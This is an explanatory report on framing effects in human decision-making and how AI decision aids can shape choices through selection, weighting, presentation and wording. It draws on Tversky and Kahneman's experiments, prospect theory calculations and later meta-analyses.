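# Framing effects and AI decision support

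## What a frame is and where a decision aid enters a choice

A framing effect is a change in a person's judgement or choice caused by a different description of the same facts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstrations in 1981, and researchers have also studied the effect in medicine, marketing and politics. Framing matters for artificial intelligence because software now selects, ranks and words much of what people read shortly before they decide. A doctor sees a risk score, a shopper sees a ranked list, and a patient with a new diagnosis may ask a chatbot about their options.

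Take a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of these people read how likely patients were to live, and others read how likely they were to die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures, per 100 patients:

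| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

One group read only the "alive" columns of the table and another read only the "dead" columns. The two sets of figures are equivalent, since each "dead" figure is 100 minus the matching "alive" figure. Yet 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this advantage seems greater when it is described as a fall in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

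Each of the two descriptions is a frame, one of several descriptions of the same decision problem. The word has other uses, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Psychology of Framing*, a long review, that no single good definition exists. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist Druckman (2001) distinguishes such frames in thought from frames in communication, the words and images a speaker uses. A software designer directly controls only frames in communication.

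The lung-cancer answers break a rule called description invariance: preferences should stay the same when someone describes a problem in an equivalent way. Tversky and Kahneman count it among the essential rules of rational choice, while theorists have been willing to give up some of the others. They add that most theories never state it, because it seems too obvious to need stating. Their comparison in the 1981 paper is with eyesight: two neighbouring mountains should not swap heights when the viewer moves. (Researchers disagree on whether every breach of the rule is a mistake, since a speaker's choice of words can itself tell the listener something.)

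A reference point is the state of affairs against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. Readers tend to compare the survival figures with death, which makes every survivor a gain, and the mortality figures with everybody living, which makes every death a loss. A reference point can also move without any change of wording. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 in an afternoon at the races and is considering a last $10 bet on a long shot. He can see the bet as a chance to gain $140 or lose $10 from where he is now, or as a chance to finish the afternoon either even or $150 down.

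One piece of arithmetic recurs throughout this research. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, use an 85% chance of winning $1,000, with a 15% chance of winning nothing:

0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850

When people choose between $800 for certain and a gamble worth $850 on average, a large majority take the $800. This is risk aversion, which means preferring a sure thing to a gamble of equal or higher expected value. Risk seeking means choosing a gamble over a sure thing when the gamble's expected value is equal or lower.

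### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

Experiments on positive and negative wording gave mixed results for years. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that researchers had been using the word "framing" for different procedures that involve different mental processes. They sorted the experiments into three types.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and the experimenter describes both as gains or both as losses. The description affects how much risk people will take. The standard example is a choice between two programmes against an epidemic, described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects* that experimenters usually give the two options the same expected value, so that a preference for one reveals an attitude to risk.

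Attribute framing is simpler and involves no gamble. The experimenter describes one property of a thing positively or negatively, and people rate the thing. Ground beef gets better ratings as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", and Flusberg and colleagues note that the difference persists when people taste the beef after reading the label. Sher and McKenzie describe a workplace example in which research teams receive more money when managers see their success rate than when they see the matching failure rate.

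Goal framing concerns appeals to do something. One version gives the advantages of acting and the other gives the disadvantages of not acting. Both encourage the same action, and the question is which is more persuasive. Druckman cites an experiment on breast self-examination. Women who read that skipping the examination lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour were more likely to examine themselves than women who read that doing it raises the chance.

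The lung-cancer problem does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Surgery and radiation both carry risks, so there is no sure option, and the rewording changes how both treatments are described at three dates. It is probably closest to attribute framing applied once to each treatment. The AI experiments need similar care. If a chatbot makes a drug sound better by quoting its success rate, that is an attribute-framing result, and it is only weak evidence on whether the same chatbot would push people towards gambles.

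Most framing experiments give each person one frame and compare groups, so they don't test whether any individual's answers change with the frame. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) instead gave each of 102 people both frames, for all three types of framing, in two sessions a week apart. They could then measure the framing effect for each person as the difference between that person's two scores.

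### The four points of entry

Tversky and Kahneman define a decision problem by its options, their possible outcomes, and the probabilities that connect the two. Advice on real decisions also covers considerations, such as pain, cost or the distance to the hospital, and how much each should count. A decision variable is an option, outcome, probability or consideration that a decision depends on, or the weight someone gives to such a consideration.

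A decision aid is a system that gives information, predictions or recommendations to a person who still makes the choice. Some aids are calculators that turn a few measurements into a risk score. Others are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can answer a patient's question in ordinary sentences.

Suppose a hospital gives its lung-cancer patients such an aid, containing exactly the figures in the table above. The aid can influence their choice at four points, even if every number it gives is correct.

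A decision aid has to show some variables and leave out others. Radiation has the higher survival rate at one year, 77 percent to 68, but surgery has the higher rate at five years, 34 percent to 22. A screen that shows only one of these comparisons will strongly influence the choice of treatment. Druckman calls this emphasis framing, in which a speaker draws attention to some of the relevant considerations and people then base their opinions on those. His example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently when it is presented as a matter of free speech than when it is presented as a matter of public safety.

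The aid can also suggest a weight for each variable. If it combines the two rows into one score and weights them equally, surgery gets 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 34 = 51, and radiation gets 0.5 × 77 + 0.5 × 22 = 49.5. If the designer raises the first-year weight to 60%, the recommendation changes to radiation, by 55 to 54.4. Few patients would have a firm view on whether the right weight is 50% or 60%.

The aid must then present its result in some form. With equal weights, it could show both scores, a ranking with surgery first, or only the word "surgery". A patient who sees only that word cannot know that surgery scored a point and a half higher.

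Finally, a decision aid can frame a choice through its wording. It can state that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and the period after it, or that 10 die. It can also use a two-sided restatement, which rewrites a probability to show both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

Description invariance applies in full only to rewording of this last kind, because only it leaves the information unchanged. A patient who sees only the one-year row knows less than a patient who sees the whole table, so they can choose differently without breaking the rule. The same is true of a patient who gets a one-word verdict. These changes may affect a decision more than any choice between "live" and "die", but an experimenter needs some other standard to call the result bad.

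Flusberg and colleagues point out that every message must take one form and not another. This includes software output, so designers cannot avoid framing by being neutral. But an aid can repair a frame as well as impose one. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1981 that people tend to treat simultaneous decisions one at a time, and that in complicated cases, such as choosing a portfolio of investments, they could not combine them without computational aids even if they wanted to.

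### What framing is not

If 90 in 100 patients survive surgery and the aid reports 80, it has given false information. A fact-checker would catch that error but would accept both "90 live" and "10 die" because both are true, so checking an aid for accuracy does not test how it frames the choice.

Framing also differs from persuasion with new arguments. In *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997) distinguish framing from traditional theories of persuasion, which focus on changes in what people believe. A chatbot that tells the patient about a new trial in favour of radiation gives a reason to choose it, while one that replaces "90 live" with "10 die" gives no new reason for either choice. Emphasis framing is close to persuasion, because the aid may emphasise a consideration that the patient had never thought of.

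Changing the list of options is also not framing in the strict sense. In *Framing Effect*, Brohmer and von Götz describe a pub with two unfamiliar beers at €5.00 and €6.50. If the pub adds a third at €9.00, more customers will choose the one at €6.50. The two original beers and their prices haven't changed, but the customer now has a different menu. An aid that draws up a shortlist can affect a choice in the same way.

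Two other effects are common in research on AI advice. Anchoring is the tendency for a number or judgement that a person sees first to influence their later estimates. A doctor who reads the aid's estimate of 70% before making her own will tend to choose a number closer to 70% than she otherwise would. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, as when the doctor approves "surgery" without opening a file that mentions the patient's weak heart. An experimenter can separate automation bias from framing by changing only the wording of the output, not its content. A doctor who approves surgery under both wordings without looking at the file is showing automation bias, while a choice that changes with the wording shows a framing effect. The two can also combine, since a person who does not check an output is unlikely to restate it in other terms, and so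 will probably adopt its frame as well as its recommendation.

### What counts as undermined judgement

Advice is meant to change people's minds, so a change of mind after using a decision aid is not evidence of harm on its own.

The clearest sign of a framing problem is that choices change with the description while the facts stay the same. Kahneman and Tversky offer a test: if people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them side by side, they should give the same answer when they see them apart. The lung-cancer readers failed this test, with a gap of 26 percentage points between the two wordings (18% versus 44%). AI amplifies framing effects if this gap is larger among people who use a decision aid than among similar people who don't, so measuring amplification requires a group without the aid. If the gap were 26 points without the aid, a gap of 35 among patients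 using it would mean the aid had amplified the effect, and a gap of 10 would mean it had reduced it. An aid can also strongly influence choices while bringing the gap close to zero, for example by persuading nearly everyone to choose surgery under both wordings.

Another standard is accuracy, which applies to decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It applies less well, if at all, to whether a patient should prefer surgery, because that depends on how much the patient values the first year against the fifth. For decisions with a right answer, researchers can count harmful flips, in which a person changes from a correct to an incorrect answer after seeing AI advice. They also have to count flips from incorrect to correct, since an aid that causes ten harmful flips and thirty helpful ones improves accuracy overall. An aid can also change which kind of error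 people make. A radiologist who starts to call a tumour on weaker evidence has lowered her response criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. She will find more tumours but also send more healthy people for biopsies, and her overall accuracy may hardly change.

The hardest cases are those in which the aid has shifted the weights and there is no right answer to check against. The standard then has to be whether the person herself would reject those weights on reflection. Tversky and Kahneman define invariance in a similar way, applying it to any two descriptions that the decision-maker would, on reflection, see as the same problem. But reflection does not always settle the choice. People were typically puzzled when Kahneman and Tversky confronted them with their conflicting answers to the epidemic problem. Even after rereading it, they still wanted the safe programme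 in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

Druckman faces a related difficulty with manipulation. Scholars have defined it as influence that leaves people with preferences they would not have had with the best available information, or that leads them to act against their interests. Either definition requires knowing what someone would have wanted in circumstances that never arose. Druckman finds some isolated cases of incompetence, but otherwise he finds that citizens use frames reasonably. Patients could vary in a similar way. A man whose daughter is getting married in eight months may look at an aid that puts 60% of the weight on the first year and fully agree with it. Another patient may follow the same recommendation and be dismayed to learn what he gave up at five years. An experimenter who records only that both chose radiation would have to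 ask them whether they agreed with the weighting.

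## Tversky and Kahneman's experiments and their explanation

Tversky and Kahneman based their 1981 paper in *Science* on ten short decision problems about an epidemic, gambles and small purchases. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered the problems in brief classroom questionnaires. Tversky and Kahneman explained the students' answers with prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options.

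### The disease problem

Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease with an expected death toll of 600. They had to choose one of two programmes, and to assume that the estimates for both were exact. One group of 152 people read about lives saved and another group of 155 read about deaths:

| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives-saved version | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose this | 1/3 probability of saving 600 people, 2/3 probability of saving nobody: 28% |
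| Deaths version | "400 people will die": 22% chose this | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that 600 people die: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the two sure programmes have the same result, and so do the two gambles. The gamble also saves as many people on average as the sure programme does:

1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200

Most people were therefore risk averse when they read about lives saved and risk seeking when they read about deaths. The share choosing the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower in the deaths version. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of respondents would have chosen the sure programme in the lives-saved version and rejected it in the deaths version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

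### Two gambles at once

Someone could reasonably prefer either programme in the disease problem, but their preference should not change with the wording. When it does, it is hard to say which answer is the mistake. Another problem in the paper does have a wrong answer, which most people chose.

In another experiment, 150 people faced two decisions together and were told to look at both before answering. In the first, they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first decision, 84% chose the sure gain, although the gamble was worth $250 on average. In the second, 87% chose the gamble. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people, and only 3% combined the risky gain with the sure loss.

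Adding up each combination gives:

- Sure gain and risky loss: a 25% chance of winning $240, and a 75% chance of losing $760 ($240 − $1,000).
- Risky gain and sure loss: a 25% chance of winning $250 ($1,000 − $750), and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The unpopular combination leaves a person $10 better off whether they are lucky or not. When 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one. No attitude to risk can justify the popular combination, so the 73% who chose it must have treated the problem as two separate choices, even though the sums were easy and the instructions encouraged people to consider both.

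People might choose carelessly when the money is imaginary, so Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with real payoffs on 126 new respondents. They divided the amounts by 50 and let one person in ten play the gambles they had chosen. They also added a third decision with only positive outcomes, so that nobody would lose money overall. Still, 60% of respondents chose the worse combination and 6% chose the better one.

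### Certainty and pseudocertainty

Three of the 1981 problems involve small prizes, and again one participant in ten, chosen at random, played for money. The experimenters settled each gamble by drawing a ball from a bag in front of the participants.

| | Win $30 | Win $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choice (77 people) | for certain: 78% | with 80% probability: 22% |
| Two-stage game (85 people) | for certain, after reaching stage two: 74% | with 80% probability, after reaching stage two: 26% |
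| Long odds (81 people) | with 25% probability: 42% | with 20% probability: 58% |

In the two-stage game, a player has a 25% chance of reaching stage two and otherwise wins nothing. The player must choose before knowing whether they will get there. Choosing the "certain" $30 in stage two therefore gives a 25% chance of $30, and choosing the alternative gives a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of $45. These are the same options as the long odds in the last row, where most people preferred the larger prize. Yet people answered the two-stage game almost as they answered the simple choice.

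The difference between the simple choice and the long odds is an example of the certainty effect, which the economist Maurice Allais discovered. Dividing both probabilities by four makes the $30 prize less attractive relative to the $45 prize, because the $30 is no longer certain. Tversky and Kahneman called the difference between the two-stage game and the long odds the "pseudocertainty effect". People seem to disregard the chance of being eliminated in stage one, since they would then get nothing whichever prize they chose, and treat the $30 as certain.

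In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a different group answered each problem in this experiment, but in 1986 they wrote that the same people answered all three in order. The unequal group sizes (77, 85 and 81) fit the earlier account better. The result doesn't depend on comparing groups, though, because another 205 people answered all three problems without payment. More than 75% of them gave matching answers to the simple choice and the two-stage game, and fewer than half gave matching answers to the two-stage game and the long odds.

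Pseudocertainty can also affect how attractive a medical treatment sounds. The 1981 paper describes unpublished work by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein on a hypothetical vaccine that cuts a person's risk of disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as "effective in half the cases" than when it was described as fully protective against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms.

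### The lost ticket

Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a $10 play and discovering that they had lost a $10 note. Of these, 88% said they would still pay for a ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it. Only 46% of them said they would buy another, even though both losses leave a person $10 poorer.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the gap with what they call psychological accounts. A person who lost the ticket adds the price of the new one to the price of the old one, and $20 seems too much for the play. A person who lost the note doesn't connect it with the play. (This is a looser case of framing than the disease problem, since losing a ticket and losing a banknote are different events.)

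A shopping problem shows the same kind of accounting. People imagined buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, and heard that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would make the trip. When it cost $125 and the jacket cost $15, only 29% said they would. The saving and the total bill were the same in both versions, so people must have been comparing the $5 with the price of the calculator.

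### How prospect theory explains the answers

In 1981, the standard theory of risky choice was expected utility theory. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest total. In standard applications the outcomes are states of wealth, so it shouldn't matter whether someone describes ending up with $400 as a gain or a loss. Prospect theory also multiplies and adds, but it uses different quantities. It also includes an earlier phase in which the person forms a mental picture of the problem.

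People simplify, or edit, a problem before they evaluate it. Tversky and Kahneman mention dropping components that the options share, combining identical outcomes, and discarding an option that is plainly worse than another. Dropping shared components explains why people ignore the first stage of the two-stage game. However, people do not make every helpful simplification. They do not spontaneously add up two decisions that they face together or convert deaths into survivors.

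In editing, people also set a reference point, the state of affairs they treat as zero. One problem in the 1986 paper isolates the effect of this reference point. A group of 126 people assumed they were $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another 128 people assumed they were $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. Of those who saw gains, 72% chose the sure option, compared with only 36% of those who saw losses. Further questions showed that changing people's starting wealth by $200 made little or no difference on its own.

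The value function then gives each gain or loss a subjective value, and each further dollar adds less than the one before. The subjective difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 is larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same is true of losses. Tripling a gain or loss therefore less than triples its subjective value, which favours the sure option among gains and the gamble among losses.

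Loss aversion means that losing a sum of money hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked people how large a prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, and the median answer was $202. Because of loss aversion, customers will forgo a discount more readily than they will pay a surcharge of the same size, so the credit-card industry asked shops to call the difference between card and cash prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

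In probability weighting, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which depends on the outcome's probability but is not equal to it. They give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. A change in probability also matters more to them near the ends of the scale, so going from a 90% to a 100% chance of winning has more influence than going from 60% to 70%.

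In 1981 these were claims about the shapes of curves, without numbers. The 1992 paper supplied formulas. For a gain of x, the value is

v(x) = x^0.88

and for a loss of x, it is

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten slightly, and the 2.25 represents loss aversion. The weight for a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, the weight would equal the probability. These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who sat at a computer for three one-hour sessions and chose between gambles and sure amounts of money.

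The formulas reproduce the certainty effect. In the simple choice, the sure $30 scores 30^0.88 = 19.9. The $45 scores 28.5, but an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.607, so the gamble scores 17.3, less than the sure $30. When the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the weights are 0.291 and 0.261. These are so close that the gamble with the larger prize scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8.

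### The disease problem worked through

The same formulas can be applied to the disease problem by entering numbers of people in place of dollar amounts. Nobody estimated these parameters from choices about lives, so the calculation illustrates how the theory works but does not measure how anyone values a life.

In the lives-saved version, the reference point is that all 600 people die, and every survivor is a gain.

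1. The sure programme saves 200 people: 200^0.88 = 105.9. A certain outcome has a weight of 1, so this is also the programme's score.
2. Saving 600 people has a value of 600^0.88 = 278.47.
3. To find the weight for a probability of 1/3, first calculate (1/3)^0.61 = 0.5116 and (2/3)^0.61 = 0.7809. They add up to 1.2925, and 1.2925^(1/0.61) = 1.5229. The weight is 0.5116 / 1.5229 = 0.336.
4. The gamble scores 0.336 × 278.47 = 93.6.

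The sure programme wins, by about 106 to 94.

In the deaths version, the reference point is that nobody dies, and every death is a loss.

1. The sure programme loses 400 people: −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −2.25 × 194.90 = −438.5.
2. Losing 600 people has a value of −2.25 × 278.47, or about −626.5.
3. The probability of that loss is 2/3. Here (2/3)^0.69 = 0.7560 and (1/3)^0.69 = 0.4686, which add up to 1.2246, and 1.2246^(1/0.69) = 1.3413. The weight is 0.7560 / 1.3413 = 0.5636.
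4. The gamble scores 0.5636 × −626.5 = −353.1.

Now the gamble has the higher value, −353 against −439. If values were proportional to lives and weights to probabilities, the two options would tie in both versions, at 200 lives saved or 400 lost, so the wording could not change their order.

In the lives-saved version, the weight of 0.336 is almost exactly the true probability, so the preference for the sure option comes almost entirely from the curved value function, which makes 600 survivors worth only 2.6 times as much as 200. In the deaths version, the curve and the weighting both favour the gamble, but the weighting has the larger effect because it gives the two-thirds chance of 600 deaths a weight of only 0.564. Loss aversion contributes nothing, although the disease problem is sometimes described as a demonstration of it. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies the value of both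 options in the deaths version, so removing it would leave the gamble ahead by the same ratio.

We also can't predict from scores of 106 and 94 that 72% of people will choose the sure programme. The scores rank the options for one imaginary person with the median parameters, and real people vary. The ranking can even be wrong for most people. In the paired gambles, the sure gain of $240 scores 240^0.88 = 124.3, while the 25% chance of $1,000 scores 0.2907 × 436.5 = 126.9. The formulas put the gamble slightly ahead, but 84% of people took the sure gain.

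Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists, which is a more basic gap. The formulas apply only after a person has adopted a reference point. To use them on the disease problem, we have to assume that people who read "saved" count from 600 deaths and people who read "die" count from none. This assumption is plausible, but it comes from the wording of the question, not from the theory.

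### Surgery, radiation and physicians

McNeil and her colleagues varied two things besides wording in their 1982 lung-cancer study. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* reports that respondents also found surgery more attractive, relative to radiation, when the treatments were named and when the information was given as life expectancy rather than cumulative probabilities. Wording, naming and the form of the information all affected the preferences of patients, graduate students and physicians.

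Medical training therefore gave no evident protection against framing. Tversky and Kahneman add that business students with a good knowledge of statistics were no less affected than clinic patients. Separate figures for the physicians are harder to find. *Puzzle*, a teaching exercise on Statistics.com, reports that 84% chose surgery when they read of 90% survival and 50% when they read of 10% mortality. It is a weak source and describes the respondents as surgeons, although the study recruited physicians.

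The overall figures also vary with the source. In the 1986 paper, 18% chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame, a gap of 26 points. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75% and 58% chose surgery, which leaves 25% and 42% for radiation, a gap of 17 points. In both accounts, radiation was chosen more often in the mortality frame. The gaps may differ because the accounts pool different versions of the questionnaire.

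The value function can explain why surgery was more popular in the lung-cancer experiment when people read about survival, even though it carries the immediate risk of death. This result seems to contradict the disease problem. If we apply the function to the number of patients in each 100, radiation's advantage during treatment, 100 survivors to 90, is worth 100^0.88 − 90^0.88 = 5.1. The same advantage is worth 7.6 when written as no deaths against 10, even before loss aversion, because the curve is steepest near the reference point. Surgery's advantage at five years shrinks slightly, from 7.1 in survivors (34 against 22) to 6.3 in deaths (66 against 78). The mortality wording therefore makes the early deaths count for more and the long-term benefit for less. This is again an illustration, with parameters from choices about money. Macchi and Zulato have a rival explanation, in which readers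 of the mortality version mistakenly add up the cumulative death figures.

In another medical problem from the 1986 paper, 72 physicians at a meeting of the California Medical Association chose between two treatments for a 40-year-old man with a tumour who would die within a month without treatment. The radical treatment offered an 80% chance of a normal life, with an expected 30 more years, and a 20% chance of imminent death. The moderate treatment offered a normal life for certain, but with only 18 expected years. Of the physicians, 65% chose the moderate treatment.

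The physicians then considered a case with much worse odds. The radical treatment gave a 20% chance of the 30 years and the moderate treatment gave a 25% chance of the 18 years. Now 68% preferred the radical treatment, since the moderate one no longer guaranteed survival.

In a final case, there was a 25% chance that the tumour was treatable, and if it was, the treatments worked as they had in the first case. The man's overall chances were thus 20% of 30 years or 25% of 18 years, the same as in the case with bad odds. But the description again contained the words "certainty of normal life", and 68% chose the moderate treatment. Of the physicians who had chosen the radical treatment at bad odds, 56% switched to the moderate one. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to pseudocertainty, in which the physicians treat survival as certain even though it is promised only if the tumour is treatable.

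These physicians all saw the three cases together and knew that a man's life was at stake. Although the patient was imaginary, this makes the result harder to dismiss than a difference between two classroom groups.

### What the failures mean for rational choice

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman were cautious about calling anyone irrational, because looking for every other way to describe a problem takes effort, and acting on the most obvious description can be a sensible way to save it. But they thought that effort alone did not explain the particular pattern of answers, and that prospect theory explained it better. They also observed that people usually don't know that another frame exists.

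A normative theory of choice describes how people ought to decide, and a descriptive theory describes how they do decide. Economists hoped that one theory could describe both. When experiments showed people breaking its rules, theorists often responded by weakening the rules. Many gave up cancellation, which requires people to ignore any event that has the same result whatever they choose. Some gave up transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

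Tversky and Kahneman argue that this strategy fails for description invariance and for dominance, the rule that one should choose an option that is better in some event and at least as good in all others. The disease problem and the paired gambles show that people break both rules, so an accurate description of their choices must allow violations that useful advice would never recommend. They conclude that no theory can be adequate both as a description and as advice. The argument depends on the two wordings of a problem being equivalent for the people who read them, which some later researchers dispute.

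Their view is not that people don't care about these rules. People follow them when it is obvious how they apply. In one problem, 88 people chose between two lotteries in which the colour of a marble determined the prize. In both lotteries 90% of the marbles were white and paid nothing. The others were:

| | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse lottery | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
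| Better lottery | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

Everyone chose the better lottery, whose result was at least as good for every colour. The experimenters then merged colours with the same result. The worse lottery became a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. The better one became a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. Merging changed none of the odds, but the worse lottery now had two ways to win and one to lose, while the better one had one way to win and two to lose. Of 124 people, 58% now chose the worse lottery, even though one in ten of them would play for real money.

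Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to a visual illusion in which the shorter of two lines looks longer. Drawing a box around the lines reveals their true lengths, but paying people to look harder would not.

Tversky and Kahneman use the comparison to answer economists who expected such errors to disappear when the stakes were high. Incentives make people pay attention for longer, which reduces carelessness but does less to correct a mistaken impression. In their 1992 paper, they cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of winning at about three times its expected value. This is good evidence that probability weighting persists when rewards are large, but the experiment did not vary the wording of a choice.

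Other economists argued that experience or markets would correct errors. Tversky and Kahneman replied in their 1986 paper that learning requires quick and accurate feedback, which managers and politicians seldom get. The results of their decisions arrive late and have many causes, and nobody finds out what would have happened under the other option. Markets do not always correct errors either. Racetrack bettors have money at stake and obvious opportunities to learn, and the market for bets on the winner is efficient. Yet bettors still underestimate how often the favourite comes second or third, by enough for someone betting against the crowd to make a profit.

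Theories of rational choice require people to resolve conflicting preferences, but neither those theories nor these findings show which preference to keep. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", and choosing the frame that best matches the later experience. They add that the frame can change the experience too. People who regard a setback as something they had to accept to get a benefit may mind it less than people who regard it as a plain loss. In such cases, Tversky and Kahneman call the adoption of a frame "an ethically significant act".

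## How large framing effects are and whether they are errors

In 1981, changing the wording of the disease problem lowered the share of people choosing the sure programme by 50 percentage points. Many later studies have found the same effect, usually at about half that size. Researchers still disagree about why it happens, and whether people who change their answers seem mistaken or sensible depends on the explanation.

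### The size of the effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Those on framing mostly use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The Salzburg psychologist Anton Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, converts d into percentages by way of a correlation, r:

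r = d / √(d² + 4)

If people choose both options about equally often overall, r is also the difference between the groups in the share choosing a given option. A d of 0.60 gives an r of 0.29, so a change of frame would raise the share choosing that option from about 36% to about 64%.

Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined more than 200 effects from about 30,000 people. He and his colleagues published another in 1999 on problems like the disease problem, and Steiger and Kühberger extended the 1998 analysis in 2018. In the 2014 Many Labs project, 36 laboratories gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers from over 100,000 people in 49 countries. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (DeKay et al., 2022) reports many tiny experiments, each with a different version of the problem. The newest large experiment, reported in *Risky-choice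 framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), had 1,697 American adults as participants.

| Study | Effect size | Gap between frames, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | | 50 |
| Kühberger, 1998 | d = 0.31 | 15 (converted) |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 1999 | | 22 |
| Many Labs, 2014 | d = 0.60 | 29 (converted) |
| Steiger and Kühberger, 2018 | d = 0.52 | 25 (converted) |
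| Im and Chen, 2022 | h = 0.61 (a similar measure, for percentages) | 30 (converted) |
| DeKay and colleagues, 2022 | | 26 |
| DeKay, 2026 | | 24 |

The 2018 estimate includes a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and leave out the rest. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, but this one came out higher than the 1998 figure. That surprised Kühberger, who concludes that framing research has no publication bias. The method may also explain the increase. According to the Simply Psychology article *Framing Effect*, Steiger and Kühberger used p-curve analysis, which uses only significant results. Tasks with large effects produce more of those, so they may have raised the estimate. The Many Labs figure doesn't have this problem, because the project counted every laboratory's result. Brohmer and von Götz report that choices reversed in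 31 of the 36 laboratories and that none of the other five found the opposite effect.

Two more replications had similar results, although this report relies on a secondary source, the Simply Psychology article, for both. A second Many Labs project (2018) found an effect roughly half as strong as the original. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) tested almost 4,000 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, and found everywhere that gains prompted caution and losses prompted risk-taking. They tested prospect theory's general pattern, so their result is less direct evidence about the effect of wording.

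A gap of 25 points doesn't mean that most people reverse their choice. In DeKay's experiment, 24% chose the gamble when they read about gains and 48% when they read about losses, so a slight majority still took the sure option in the loss version. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, gave both versions of a disease problem to the same people, and only about 20% changed their answer. (Some may have noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent.)

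The evidence on other types of framing is patchier. Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis of how framing affects consumers' views of food. It covers 25 studies and found an overall effect of d = 0.47, but 0.82 for attitudes and only 0.05 for what people intended to do. For moral judgements, McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of 0.50, with some evidence of publication bias. Goal framing has an effect of about 0.10 at most, which converts to 5 points. A decision aid that describes a drug by its success rate may therefore improve a patient's opinion of the drug much more than it changes whether the patient takes it.

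### What makes the effect larger or smaller

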